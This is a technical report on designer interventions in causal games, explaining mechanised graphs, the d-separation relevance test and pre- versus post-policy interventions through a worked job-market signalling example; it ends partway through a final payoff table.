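# Designer interventions on causal games: changing payoffs, information and policies to change equilibrium behaviour

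## Games as causal diagrams

A causal game is a model of a situation in which several self-interested agents make decisions that affect one another. Its core is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Some variables in the diagram are decisions, which have no probabilities until the agents choose how to act. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model because no existing framework supported both causal and strategic reasoning. It helps anyone who sets the rules under which others choose, such as a government writing a tax, a firm planning a hiring procedure, or an engineer building a system of interacting software agents. This person, called the designer, can change the agents' payoffs, what they observe, or how one of them acts, and wants to know how everyone will behave afterwards.

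Past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of an intervention. Suppose employers in a town have always hired graduates readily, because most people willing to study for years are hard-working. The government sees from its records that graduates get jobs, so it makes university free to raise employment. Lazy people now enrol as well, so a degree becomes weaker evidence of hard work, employers grow choosier, and many of the new graduates stay unemployed. The records were accurate, but they came from a time when employers had a reason to trust degrees, and the policy removed that reason. The Lucas critique in economics is that a forecast can go badly wrong if it holds people's decision rules fixed while the policy behind those rules changes.

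The designer needs causal diagrams to keep track of which events cause which, and game theory to work out how each agent's way of deciding depends on the payoffs, the probabilities and the other agents.

### Causal diagrams and the do-operator

It is easiest to start without agents. Take three facts about a job applicant: temperament (hard-working or lazy), education (university or not) and the outcome of the application (hired or not). Temperament influences education, and education influences hiring, so the diagram has one arrow from temperament to education and one from education to hiring. A Bayesian network is a diagram of this kind, with no cycles, together with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The product of the tables is the probability of any complete state of affairs:

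P(temperament, education, hiring) = P(temperament) · P(education | temperament) · P(hiring | education)

The missing arrows matter as much as the ones present. No arrow runs from temperament to hiring, so once we know that an applicant went to university, learning that the firm hired them gives us no further evidence about their temperament.

In a causal Bayesian network, the arrows represent causes, not just correlations, so we can use the network to reason about interventions, which are changes someone makes from outside. The simplest intervention sets a variable to a value regardless of what its causes would have produced, and is written, for example, as do(education = university). To compute its effect, we delete the arrows into the variable, drop its table from the product, and leave all the other tables unchanged. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova,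 2025), a review for practitioners, calls the shortened product the truncated factorisation.

Observing a variable's value and setting it by intervention can then give different probabilities for other variables. Suppose that half of all applicants are hard-working, that half of the hard-working ones go to university, and that no lazy one does. Every graduate is hard-working, so P(hard-working | university) = 1. But if an outside authority sends an applicant to university regardless of temperament, the probability that the applicant is hard-working is still 1/2, written P(hard-working | do(university)) = 1/2, because going to university does not change anyone's temperament.

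A softer intervention changes the table for education without fixing its value. For example, an authority might use a lottery that sends each applicant to university with probability 1/2, or it might give education a new parent, such as family income. The rule is the same, except that the new table replaces the old one in the product.

### Decisions, payoffs and equilibrium

In a causal game, agents control some of the variables. Each decision variable belongs to one agent, and the game gives no table for it because the agent supplies one. Each utility variable gives one agent's numerical payoff and has arrows from the variables that the payoff depends on. All other variables are chance variables, with tables as before. An arrow into a decision variable is an information link, meaning that the agent observes the variable at the arrow's tail before acting. If there is no arrow from a variable,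 the agent acts without observing it. Game trees represent this lack of information with an information set, a group of branching points that the player cannot tell apart.

Hammond and colleagues require that the diagram, once completed with the tables the agents supply at their decisions, be a causal Bayesian network whatever those tables are. The arrows must therefore give the right answers about interventions for every way the agents might behave, including ways in which nobody has behaved so far.

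The table that an agent supplies at one decision D is its decision rule, written π_D(d | pa_D), the probability of action d given the values pa_D that the agent observes. An agent's decision rules together form its policy, and the policies of all agents form a policy profile, π. A profile fills every gap in the diagram, so every event now has a probability, and each agent i has an expected utility

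E_π[Uⁱ] = Σ u · P^π(Uⁱ = u),

which adds up each possible payoff u weighted by its probability under π. (An agent with several utility variables adds their expectations together.) A policy is a best response if no other policy gives its owner a higher expected utility while the other agents' policies stay as they are. A Nash equilibrium is a profile made up entirely of best responses:

E_π[Uⁱ] ≥ E_(π̂ⁱ, π⁻ⁱ)[Uⁱ] for every agent i and every alternative policy π̂ⁱ,

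where π⁻ⁱ stands for the policies of everyone except i. The condition is a weak one. It rules out only gains that an agent can make by changing alone, and a game can easily have several equilibria that differ in who does well.

Once the profile is fixed, the game is an ordinary causal network and the do-operator applies to it as before. Vonk and colleagues give an example from international security. A state is equally likely to have strong or weak forces, and it sends an adversary either an explicit or a vague threat of retaliation. In one equilibrium, the state is explicit exactly when it is strong, and the adversary attacks exactly when the state is weak. An observer who sees an explicit threat can expect the state to avoid attack and get a payoff of 1. If allies force the state to be explicit every time, its expected payoff is 0, because half the time it is weak, is attacked and gets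 −1. This calculation assumes that the adversary keeps acting as it did before, but a designer cannot rely on that assumption.

### The hiring game

The running example goes back to Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), with numbers from Hammond and colleagues. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with probability 1/2 each, and knows which. The worker decides whether to go to university. A firm then uses an automated hiring system to decide whether to offer the worker a job. It sees the worker's education but not their temperament. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff. University lowers a hard-working worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2, whether or not they are hired. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard-working worker and −2 for hiring a lazy one. It gets −1 for rejecting a hard-working worker, as a missed opportunity, and 0 for rejecting a lazy one. Each cell below lists the worker's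 payoff first and the firm's second.

| Worker | Firm hires | Firm rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-working, university | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Hard-working, no university | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Lazy, university | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Lazy, no university | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

The diagram has five variables: temperament T, the worker's decision D¹, the firm's decision D², and the two payoffs U¹ and U². Information links run from T to D¹ and from D¹ to D². The worker's payoff has incoming arrows from T, D¹ and D², and the firm's payoff has them from T and D². University does not affect productivity in this game, so it can help the worker only by changing what the firm believes.

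In this report, g always means going to university, ¬g not going, and j a job offer. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) uses the same game but swaps g and ¬g in some of its examples. In one of them, a worker who always plays g earns 5, which is possible only for a worker who never pays for university.

To find the equilibria, we start with the firm. Let b be the probability that the worker is hard-working, given the education the firm sees. The firm's expected payoff is 3b − 2(1 − b) = 5b − 2 from hiring and −b from rejecting. The firm therefore hires if b is above 1/3, rejects if b is below 1/3, and is indifferent if b is exactly 1/3.

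For each type of worker, the best choice depends only on x − y, where x is the probability that the firm hires a graduate and y is the probability that it hires a non-graduate. A hard worker expects 5x − 1 from going to university and 5y from not going, and so goes if x − y is more than 1/5. A lazy worker expects 5x − 2 from going and 5y from not going, and so goes if x − y is more than 2/5. These two thresholds leave only a few cases to consider.

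If the gap is below 1/5, nobody goes to university. Every worker is then a non-graduate, and half of them are hard-working. Since 1/2 is above 1/3, the firm hires them all, so y = 1. The gap then cannot be positive for any x, so nobody wants to change strategy. These are the no-university equilibria. The worker gets the job without paying for a degree, for a payoff of 5. The firm's treatment of graduates, x, can be anything from 0 to 1, because the firm never meets a graduate. Meeting one is off the equilibrium path, which means it never happens when everyone plays the equilibrium.

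If the gap is exactly 1/5, lazy workers don't get a degree, and hard workers are indifferent and get one with some probability a. If a were zero, the firm would hire every non-graduate (y = 1), and a gap of 1/5 would require x = 6/5, which is not a probability. So a is positive, every graduate is a hard worker, the firm hires all graduates (x = 1), and y must be 4/5. The firm hires non-graduates only some of the time if it is indifferent about them, which means b = 1/3. The share of hard workers among non-graduates is (1 − a)/(2 − a), and setting this equal to 1/3 gives a = 1/2. This is the mixed equilibrium, a single profile rather than a range. A hard worker gets 5 − 1 = 4 with a degree and 5 · 4/5 = 4 without one, and a lazy worker also gets 4, so the average is 4.

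If the gap were between 1/5 and 2/5, all hard workers would go to university and no lazy ones would. The firm would then hire every graduate and nobody else, which would make the gap 1 and contradict the assumption. So with these payoffs, degrees don't perfectly separate hard workers from lazy ones in any equilibrium, because a lazy worker would gain 5 from a guaranteed job and lose only 2 by going to university.

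The remaining case is a gap of 2/5 or more. Some lazy workers could stay away only if the gap were exactly 2/5, which would make them indifferent. But then every non-graduate would be lazy and get no job, while at least half of the graduates would be hard-working and every graduate would get a job, so the gap would again be 1, not 2/5. Everyone therefore goes to university. Half of the graduates are hard-working, the firm hires every graduate, and y must be no more than 3/5 to keep lazy workers from dropping out. In these all-university equilibria, the worker's average payoff is half of 4 plus half of 3, or 7/2.

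| Equilibrium | Who goes to university | Chance of a job with degree (x) | Chance of a job without (y) | Worker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-university | Nobody | Anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Mixed | Half of the hard workers | 1 | 4/5 | 4 |
| All-university | Everybody | 1 | Anything from 0 to 3/5 | 7/2 |

The firm's average payoff is 1/2 in all of these equilibria, so only the worker's payoff depends on which one occurs. The payoffs do not determine which one that will be. Refinements of Nash equilibrium, which place stricter requirements on behaviour off the equilibrium path, may rule some out, but a designer who starts from this game has to consider more than one possible equilibrium both before and after the intervention.

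### Mechanisms, and why their arrows can form a cycle

The derivation used dependencies that have no arrows in the five-variable diagram. The firm's best rule depended on the worker's rule, through b, and the worker's best rule depended on the firm's rule, through the gap x − y. Both best rules also depended on the payoffs. A designer who changes the payoffs is interested in these dependencies, which the mechanised graph shows.

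It is built in two steps. First, every variable gets an extra parent, called its mechanism variable, which represents the table that governs it. The mechanism of a decision is a decision rule, and the mechanism of a chance or utility variable is a set of parameters, such as the odds of each temperament or the scale of payoffs. Second, each decision rule gets an arrow from every other mechanism that is relevant to it, meaning that changing that mechanism can change which rules are rational for the decision. For agents who play best responses, a test on the diagram alone can find these arrows.

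In the hiring game, three mechanisms have arrows into the worker's rule: the worker's own payoffs, the firm's rule and the odds of each temperament. The firm's rule likewise has arrows from the firm's own payoffs, the worker's rule and the odds of each temperament. There is no arrow from the firm's payoffs to the worker's rule, because a worker who knows how the firm will act doesn't need to know why. A change in the firm's payoffs can still alter the worker's rule indirectly, by altering the firm's rule.

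The arrow from the odds to the worker's rule is a little surprising, since the worker already knows their own temperament. It is there because the probability of being lazy can be zero. In that case, the worker's plan for what to do when lazy doesn't affect their expected payoff, so any such plan, however foolish, can be part of a best response. If the probability is positive, foolish plans lower the expected payoff and are no longer part of a best response.

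The two decision rules depend on each other, so they form a cycle. If hard workers study and lazy ones do not, the firm's best reply is to hire only graduates. A lazy worker then gains by studying, so everyone studies. Half of the graduates are now hard-working, and the firm still hires them. It meets no non-graduates, so it has no reason to regret its rule of rejecting them. The result is an equilibrium in which everyone goes to university. If instead nobody studies at the start, the firm hires non-graduates, nobody has a reason to study, and the process stops immediately at a different equilibrium. Education still comes before hiring, and the original diagram still has no cycles, so no event causes itself. The cycle among the mechanisms is a set of conditions that must hold together, and like simultaneous equations, they may have one solution, many or none.

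For the conditions to be definite, the modeller has to state how agents choose their rules. Hammond and colleagues do this with rationality relations, one for each decision. Given the values of the other relevant mechanisms, a rationality relation yields the set of decision rules that the agent might adopt. Under the best-response relation,

π_D ∈ r_D(the other mechanisms) if and only if π_D maximises E[Uⁱ] given those mechanisms.

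Each relation has to yield a set of rules because agents are often indifferent between them. When nobody goes to university, the firm's relation yields every rule that hires non-graduates, however it treats graduates, which is why the value of x was free. The set must contain at least one rule. A profile that satisfies all the relations is a rational outcome of the game. If every agent has a single decision, as in the hiring game, the rational outcomes under best response are exactly the Nash equilibria, and at least one always exists.

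Best response is only one possible relation. Another might admit any rule within a small amount ε of the best, for agents who settle for good enough, and the formalism would even accept agents who act at random. The choice of relation is therefore a substantive assumption about the people or programs involved, in addition to the causal assumptions in the diagram, and the designer's predictions can be no better than that assumption. Hammond and colleagues also assume that all agents know the parameters of the game, which is convenient for the theory but often doubtful in practice, since a real firm may have only a vague idea of how many applicants are lazy.

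Games differ in this respect from ordinary causal modelling, which usually assumes that mechanisms are independent, so changing the table for one variable leaves the tables for the others unchanged. The do-operator relies on this assumption when it leaves all the other tables alone. In a game, the assumption fails for decision rules, and the arrows into them show where. Whether the rules actually change depends on whether agents learn of an intervention before they choose (a pre-policy intervention) or not (a post-policy one).

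The difference between an act and a rule also matters when someone only observes the game. An observer who sees one worker go to university can rule out the no-university equilibria. The worker's expected payoff is then 4 or 7/2, depending on which remaining equilibrium the agents are playing. If the observer instead learns that the worker's rule is to go to university whatever their temperament, the observer can also rule out the mixed equilibrium, so the expected payoff must be 7/2.

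### Where the formalism comes from

Causal diagrams of games descend from the influence diagram, which Ronald Howard, James Matheson and other decision analysts developed in the 1970s to draw the choices of a single agent. Koller and Milch (2003), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended it to several agents and defined when the rule at one decision matters to the choice of rule at another. They were largely interested in computation, and their 2001 conference paper of the same title had used this notion of relevance to split large games into smaller ones and solve them in sequence, which took much less computation. The arrows between chance variables in their diagrams need not be causal, so the diagrams support predictions but not, in general, questions about interventions. In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid introduced the idea of giving each variable's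 distribution its own node, though he did not study how such nodes depend on one another. In *What Is a Causal Graph?* (2024), he surveys the ways of drawing causal problems and suggests that diagrams with explicit nodes for interventions are the cleanest. Hammond and colleagues (2023) combined causal arrows, several agents, and mechanisms that respond to one another, but their theory treated a change as known either to all agents or to none. Mishra and colleagues (2024) allowed each agent to know of any part of the designer's changes, and proved that every intervention breaks down into four basic operations: fixing a variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one. Their examples are small teaching games, and they leave tests on larger ones to future work. Vonk and colleagues (2025) found that practical applications of this whole line of work were still scarce.

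## Stating the goal and finding which changes can reach it

Before choosing an intervention, the designer has to state what the altered game should achieve. Mishra and colleagues distinguish two kinds of goal. A qualitative goal concerns dependence, and typically requires that one decision rule not depend on one mechanism. The government in the hiring game might want the firm's hiring rule to be independent of the worker's rule for going to university, so that applicants cannot shift the firm's standards by changing their behaviour. A quantitative goal puts a bound on a number, such as the probability that the worker gets a job, one agent's expected payoff, or the sum of everyone's payoffs.

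The diagram alone is enough to check a qualitative goal, because it requires independence whatever the payoffs and probabilities are. Checking a quantitative goal requires those numbers and the equilibria. Suppose the government wants applicants to get a job with probability at least 0.9. In the no-university and all-university equilibria, the firm hires everyone. In the mixed equilibrium, the quarter of applicants with a degree are always hired, and the other three quarters are hired with probability 4/5, so the overall probability is 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.85. The original game therefore meets the goal in some equilibria but not in the mixed one, and the government has to specify whether the bound must hold in all of them.

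Reaching a qualitative goal can also leave everyone worse off. For example, a law requiring the firm to reject every applicant makes the firm's rule independent of the worker's. But the worker then gets at most 0 and the firm averages −1/2, whereas in the original equilibria the worker gets at least 7/2 and the firm gets 1/2.

One practical reason to want a qualitative goal is that cycles among decision rules make games harder to solve. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) shows that equilibria are easier to compute when the relevance graph, which contains only the decision rules and the arrows between them, has no cycle. According to *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), when there is a cycle, software agents that learn by trial and error may end up with rules that do not fit together if each searches separately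 for a good rule. One remedy is to have the agents search jointly, and another is for the designer to remove the cycle.

### Four operations

Mishra and colleagues define an intervention as a map from the set of probability distributions that the game's rational outcomes produce to a new set. They build all interventions from four operations. The first, third and fourth act on what they call object-level variables, the ordinary variables of the game as opposed to their mechanisms.

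1. Replace the table of an object-level variable. The new table can fix the variable at one value, as in do(D¹ = g), or leave it random, and it can use different parents from the old one.
2. Replace a mechanism. For a chance or utility variable, this means new parameters. For a decision, it means a new rationality relation, which might fix the decision rule outright.
3. Add an object-level variable, with its own table and its own arrows. The government could introduce an aptitude test that depends on temperament and whose result the firm sees.
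4. Remove an object-level variable. Any variable that depended on it then needs a table without it.

After the first, third or fourth operation, the designer has to work out the arrows between mechanisms again, because changing the ordinary diagram can affect which mechanisms matter to which decisions.

Adding or cutting a single arrow is a special case of the first operation. The designer adds an arrow from X to Y by replacing Y's table with one that also has X as a parent, and cuts the arrow by replacing the table with one that leaves X out. When Y is a decision, the change affects what kind of rule the agent can choose. The firm's rule consists of two hiring probabilities, one for graduates and one for non-graduates. If the firm could also see temperament, its rule would need four probabilities, and if it could see nothing, just one. When Y is a chance or utility variable, no agent chooses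 its table, so the designer has to supply the new one. When an arrow is cut, Mishra and colleagues average the old table over the values of the lost parent, so the new table can depend on how the agents were behaving.

The order of two operations matters when they act on the same variable. Applying do(X = a) and then do(X = b) leaves X at b, while the reverse order leaves it at a. Similarly, if the government first makes admission depend on family income and then assigns places by lottery, income has no influence on admission. If it sets up the lottery first and then adds the arrow from income, income does influence admission.

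Mishra and colleagues prove that the four operations are sound (each one is an intervention in the sense of their definition) and complete (a series of them can reproduce any intervention). To prove completeness, they add every variable of the new game, remove every variable of the old one, and attach the right rationality relation to each decision. For the hiring game, with its five variables and two decisions, this recipe takes twelve operations even to raise the firm's loss from hiring a lazy worker, which one operation can do directly. As the paper notes, shorter series exist when the old and new games overlap, but the theorem gives no method for finding them or for choosing a good change. The first operation is also redundant, since removing a variable and adding it back with a new table has the same effect.

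*Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) divides interventions differently, into four families, all of which involve solving the system again after the edit. It guarantees a well-defined result when the edited system has a unique solution. Mishra and colleagues don't need uniqueness, because their operations act on whole sets of outcomes.

### D-separation

To find which changes can reach a qualitative goal, the designer needs to know which mechanisms matter to which decisions. The test uses d-separation, a method for determining which variables are independent by looking at a diagram.

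Take two variables X and Z, and a set Y of variables whose values we already know. A path between X and Z is a sequence of arrows connecting them, whichever way the arrows point, that visits no variable twice. The arrows at each variable W along the path form one of three patterns:

- In a chain, A → W → B, the path is open at W unless W is in Y.
- In a fork, A ← W → B, the path is also open at W unless W is in Y.
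- In a collider, A → W ← B, the path is closed at W unless Y contains W or some variable downstream of W.

A path is closed if it is closed at any point. If every path between X and Z is closed, Y d-separates them, so they are independent given Y in every probability distribution that fits the diagram. If any path is open, they are dependent given Y in at least one such distribution.

In the hiring game, knowing the worker's education closes the chain from temperament through education to hiring. The other paths between temperament and hiring are already closed, because each runs through a payoff variable that is an unobserved collider. Education therefore d-separates temperament from hiring.

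Colliders are the least intuitive of the three patterns, and they matter most for games. Education is a collider because the worker's rule and temperament both influence it. Before anyone sees the worker's education, knowing the rule gives no information about temperament. Once the firm sees that the worker has a degree, knowing the rule helps it infer temperament. A graduate is certainly hard-working if only hard workers go to university under the rule, but is hard-working with probability 1/2 if everyone goes.

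### The test for relevance

Hammond and colleagues derive their test from the formula for expected utility. When an agent chooses a rule π_D for decision D, the expected value of one of its utility variables U is

E[U] = Σ u · P(u | d, pa_D) · π_D(d | pa_D) · P(pa_D),

where the sum runs over payoffs u, actions d and observations pa_D. The agent controls the factor in the middle. The rest of the game enters only through the other two factors, which are the chance of each payoff after each action and observation, and the chance of making each observation in the first place. A mechanism that cannot change either factor cannot change which rules are best.

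Each factor gives one condition, which the designer checks on the diagram with its mechanism variables but with no arrows between mechanisms. A mechanism M is relevant to the rule at D, for an agent who plays best responses, if and only if at least one of these holds:

- Payoff condition: given D and what the agent observes at D, M is not d-separated from the agent's utility variables downstream of D.
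- Observation condition: given nothing, M is not d-separated from what the agent observes at D.

The test assumes that D influences at least one of the agent's own payoffs. Otherwise the agent is indifferent between all rules, and no mechanism matters to the choice.

The observation condition is needed because a best response can include a bad plan for a situation that never arises, which is also why the odds of each temperament matter to the worker's rule. To show this, the proof uses a game in which the agent observes a 0 or a 1 and gets a higher payoff for choosing action 1 than action 0. At first, the mechanism always produces a 1, so a rule that chooses action 0 after observing a 0 can still be a best response. The proof then changes the mechanism so that 0 occurs with positive probability, and the same rule is no longer a best response.

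Applied to the hiring game, the test gives the following results.

| Mechanism | Decision rule | Payoff condition | Observation condition | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's rule | Firm's | Holds | Holds | Yes |
| Odds of each temperament | Firm's | Holds | Holds | Yes |
| Firm's payoffs | Firm's | Holds | Fails | Yes |
| Worker's payoffs | Firm's | Fails | Fails | No |
| Firm's rule | Worker's | Holds | Fails | Yes |
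| Odds of each temperament | Worker's | Fails | Holds | Yes |
| Worker's payoffs | Worker's | Holds | Fails | Yes |
| Firm's payoffs | Worker's | Fails | Fails | No |

The first row shows the dependence the government wants to break. The worker's rule matters to the firm by two routes. One is Π_D¹ → D¹ ← T → U², where Π_D¹ stands for the worker's rule. Education (D¹) is a collider on this route, and the firm observes it, so the route is open. To judge what a degree indicates about temperament, the firm has to know who goes to university, and temperament affects the firm's payoff. The other route is the single arrow Π_D¹ → D¹. The worker's rule determines whether the firm ever meets a graduate or a non-graduate, and so which parts of its own rule the firm can choose carelessly without lowering its payoff.

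Koller and Milch's original test used only the payoff condition and applied only to decision rules. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* extended it to the tables of chance and utility variables. The payoff condition alone is the right test for agents who choose sensibly even in situations that never arise. For such agents, the odds of each temperament would no longer affect the worker's rule, because a worker who knows their own temperament has the same best action however rare that temperament is. The designer therefore has to choose a rationality assumption before drawing the arrows between mechanisms.

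### Breaking a dependence

The government can make the firm's rule independent of the worker's by fixing the firm's rule directly, for example with the law that makes the firm reject everyone. Mishra and colleagues consider this somewhat against the spirit of mechanism design, the branch of economics in which designers try to bring about good outcomes while leaving people free to make their own rational choices.

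The other option is to change an object-level variable so that both routes close. If the government forces everyone to go to university, do(D¹ = g), it removes the arrows into education from temperament and from the worker's rule. The first route used both arrows and the second used the arrow from the worker's rule, so the worker's rule no longer matters to the firm, and the cycle between the two rules disappears. A lottery for university places would do the same.

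Mishra and colleagues ask for a new education table with no parents, which is more than the goal requires. Both routes begin with the arrow from the worker's rule to education, so cutting that arrow is enough. Suppose an admissions office could recognise hard workers and sent exactly those to university. Education would still depend on temperament, but the firm would have no reason to think about the worker's rule. It would have to think about the admissions office's rule instead, as can easily happen when an intervention hands one party's decision to another.

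Fixing the worker's rule at "always go to university" produces the same behaviour from the worker, but it acts on the mechanism and leaves the arrow from the worker's rule to education in place. Both routes therefore stay open, and the firm's rule still depends on the worker's rule, which now has a fixed value.

Object-level changes can also add or remove arrows between mechanisms. Mishra and colleagues prove that changing the table of a variable X removes the arrow from a mechanism M to a decision rule if every route between them contains an arrow into X that the change cuts. A change that opens a route where none existed adds an arrow. For example, if the firm could not see education at first, revealing it would make the worker's rule matter to the firm.

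Hiding education has a side effect that this result does not cover. Suppose the government stops firms from seeing degrees, perhaps to protect privacy. This cuts the arrow from education to hiring, which is on neither of the two routes, but both routes still close because the firm no longer observes education. The collider on the first route is now closed, and the observation condition has nothing left to apply to. The worker's rule therefore stops mattering to the firm, as Mishra and colleagues also find. The result about side effects gives one way that arrows between mechanisms can disappear. To find every arrow that disappears, a designer has to run the relevance test again on the altered diagram.

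Mishra and colleagues use the minimum intervention set to determine how many variables a designer has to change to break a dependence. For each route, they list the variables that have an incoming arrow on it, since changing one of those variables can cut the route. They then look for a smallest set that includes at least one variable from every list, called a minimum hitting set. They propose the size of this set as a measure of how robust the dependence is to outside changes.

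For the dependence of the firm's rule on the worker's, the first route's list is {D¹, U²} and the second's is {D¹}, so the minimum intervention set is {D¹}. This calculation counts the arrow from the worker's rule into education, as Mishra and colleagues' worked example does. Their formal definition, as printed, counts only arrows from object-level variables, so the second route's list would be empty and no set of variables could break the dependence.

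Counting arrows from mechanisms fixes the example but makes the measure nearly useless. A mechanism influences the rest of the game only through the variable it governs, so every route from it starts with the arrow into that variable. Changing that variable therefore cuts every route, and the minimum intervention set never has more than one member.

The measure is more informative when the designer cannot change the variable itself. Mishra and colleagues point out that designers usually cannot change chance variables, and a government can hardly change people's temperaments. Suppose the government wants the firm's rule not to depend on the odds of each temperament, written Θ_T. There are again two routes, Θ_T → T → U² and Θ_T → T → D¹. Because the government cannot change temperament, it has to change both the firm's payoff and education, so the minimum intervention set is {U², D¹}. For instance,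 it could assign university places by lottery and arrange compensation so that the firm's payoff is the same for hard-working and lazy workers. The lottery alone would not be enough, because the firm hires only if at least a third of applicants are hard-working and so would still want to know the odds. If the government only arranged compensation, the odds could still determine whether the firm ever meets a graduate.

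### Keeping the same dependences

Sometimes the designer wants to change what agents know without changing which mechanisms matter to whom. Mishra and colleagues call an intervention incentive invariant if the same pairs of a mechanism and a decision rule have at least one open route before and after it. Hiding education from the firm is not incentive invariant, because it removes the arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's.

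Letting the firm see temperament as well as education meets the goal. Rerunning the relevance test with this change gives the same arrows between mechanisms, but the equilibria are different. The firm now hires every hard-working applicant and rejects every lazy one, whereas lazy applicants got a job with probability at least 4/5 in every original equilibrium. The firm's average payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/2.

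Incentive invariance does not capture this because it depends only on whether at least one route remains, not on which one. When the firm sees temperament, it no longer draws conclusions about the worker from a degree, so that route closes. The worker's rule still counts as relevant, but only because it determines which situations never arise. The arrow is therefore unchanged, although the dependence that shaped the firm's hiring is now only a technicality.

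Changes to payoffs are a simpler example of the same limitation. If the government raises tuition fees, the numbers in the worker's payoff table change but no arrows do. The change is therefore incentive invariant, even if its only purpose is to move the equilibrium.

### What a missing or a present arrow means

If the test gives no arrow from a mechanism to a decision rule, then changing that mechanism alone cannot change the agent's best response, whatever the payoffs and probabilities are. This conclusion requires no numbers, but it assumes that the diagram is right and that the agents play best responses.

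One part of the game can influence another indirectly even when no arrow joins them. The firm's payoffs, for example, can influence the worker's rule through the firm's rule. To rule out any influence, the designer has to check that no chain of arrows leads from one to the other. Suppose again that the firm cannot see education. The worker's payoffs still matter to the worker's rule, but neither that rule nor education now has an arrow to the firm's rule or its decision. A tuition subsidy, however large, therefore cannot affect whom the firm hires, and the government can drop subsidies from its options without solving the game.

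The presence of an arrow shows much less. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) explains that if Koller and Milch's test marks a mechanism as relevant, it is relevant for some choice of parameters and some policy profile, but it may not be relevant in the actual game. When the firm cannot see education, the test still gives an arrow from the firm's rule to the worker's. But in the running example, a degree costs the worker 1 or 2 whether or not the firm hires them, and a degree the firm cannot see does not improve their chances. The worker therefore skips university whatever the firm does. The firm's rule would matter if, say, graduates earned a higher wage, because a degree would then be worth more to a worker who expected to be hired.

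The arrows also don't show the sign or size of an effect. A subsidy for going to university and a tax on it change the same mechanism and act through the same arrows, so the designer needs the actual payoffs to tell their effects apart.

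## Deciding who knows of the change before choosing

The effect of a change depends on whether the agents know of it when they choose their policies. In a pre-policy intervention they know, so each can pick a policy that suits the altered game. The designer predicts the effect by altering the game and then finding its equilibria. In a post-policy intervention the agents don't know, so they keep the policies that suited the original game, and only the consequences of those policies change. The designer therefore finds the equilibria before altering the game.

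Hammond and colleagues point out that pre-policy and post-policy interventions differ in what the agents know, not in the order of play, despite their names. Suppose a government secretly decides who will go to university before anyone has applied. The intervention is post-policy, even though it came first, because nobody could take it into account. If the government instead announces a lottery for places that it will hold in three years, the intervention is pre-policy, because firms can adjust their hiring rules now.

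A player can also observe the result of a change without knowing of the change. Under the secret scheme, the firm still sees that an applicant has a degree. But it chose its rule for graduates believing that workers decide for themselves whether to study, and it applies that rule to the worker the government sent to study.

Vonk and colleagues classify their deterrence example, in which allies force a state to make explicit threats, as post-policy. The adversary still treats an explicit threat as a sign of strength. If it knew about the allies' pressure, it would learn nothing from the threat and would have to rely on the prior odds that the state is strong. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls the pre-policy kind a "pre-strategy intervention" and applies it while software agents are still learning, to guide them towards a desired outcome.

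### Drawing the two kinds of change

Hammond and colleagues draw a post-policy intervention in the mechanised graph as a change to an object-level variable. To send the worker to university in secret, the designer cuts the arrows into education, D¹, and sets D¹ to g. The decision rules, including the firm's, and the arrows between them stay the same.

In the graph, a pre-policy intervention is a change to a mechanism variable. The designer cuts the arrows into the worker's rule, Π_D¹, and sets that rule to "always go". The arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's rule remains, so the firm's rule must now be a best response to the worker's new rule.

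In a causal network without agents, both drawings give the same probabilities. With a single agent, they can differ: if rain becomes more likely, a walker takes an umbrella only if she learns of the change. Hammond and colleagues regard the drawings as essentially equivalent for a single agent with good enough memory, which is right for a change to the agent's only decision but not for every change.

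Mishra and colleagues instead specify separately which variable an intervention changes and which agents see it, so an object-level change can be public. When they use do(D¹ = g) to stop the worker's rule from mattering to the firm, they assume the firm knows that everyone must go to university. Hammond and colleagues use the same expression for a change the firm doesn't know about.

### Forced university and the lottery

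Suppose the government sends the worker to university whatever their temperament, and the firm does not know. The worker gets a job with probability x, the firm's chance of hiring a graduate, and pays 1 or 2 for the degree with equal probability. The expected payoff is

½(5x − 1) + ½(5x − 2) = 5x − 3/2.

In the mixed and all-university equilibria, the firm hires every graduate, so x = 1 and the worker expects 7/2. In the no-university equilibria, x can be anything from 0 to 1. If q is this unobserved value, the worker expects 5q − 3/2, which ranges from −3/2 to 7/2. Hammond and colleagues list only the two ends of this range, −3/2 if the firm would reject every graduate and 7/2 if it would hire every graduate. A firm that would hire half of them is equally consistent with equilibrium, and the worker then expects 1.

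Now suppose the government makes the policy public. The firm knows that half of all graduates are hard-working, which is above its threshold of 1/3, so it hires them. The worker gets 7/2 whichever equilibrium the town was in before. If it was a no-university equilibrium, the announcement alone raises the worker's payoff by 5(1 − q) and the firm's expected payoff from q − 1/2 to 1/2. Whether the worker knows of the policy makes no difference, since the government has taken over the worker's only decision.

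Hammond and colleagues' example of a pre-policy intervention is a public lottery that sends each worker to university with probability 1/2. Half of the graduates and half of the non-graduates are now hard-working, so the firm hires everyone. The worker always gets the 5 for a job and pays an average of 3/2 for university half the time:

5 − ½ · 3/2 = 17/4.

The answer is unique this time because the firm meets both kinds of applicant and strictly prefers to hire both. The worker does not follow the lottery in any equilibrium of the original game, so nobody could have predicted its effect by waiting for workers to adopt it on their own.

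If the government kept the lottery secret, the firm would keep using its old hiring probabilities, x for graduates and y for non-graduates, and the worker's expected payoff would be 5(x + y)/2 − 3/4. The table gives the worker's expected payoff in all four cases, depending on which equilibrium held before the change.

| Equilibrium before | University, secret | University, public | Lottery, secret | Lottery, public |
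|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-university | 5q − 3/2 | 7/2 | 7/4 + 5q/2 | 17/4 |
| Mixed | 7/2 | 7/2 | 15/4 | 17/4 |
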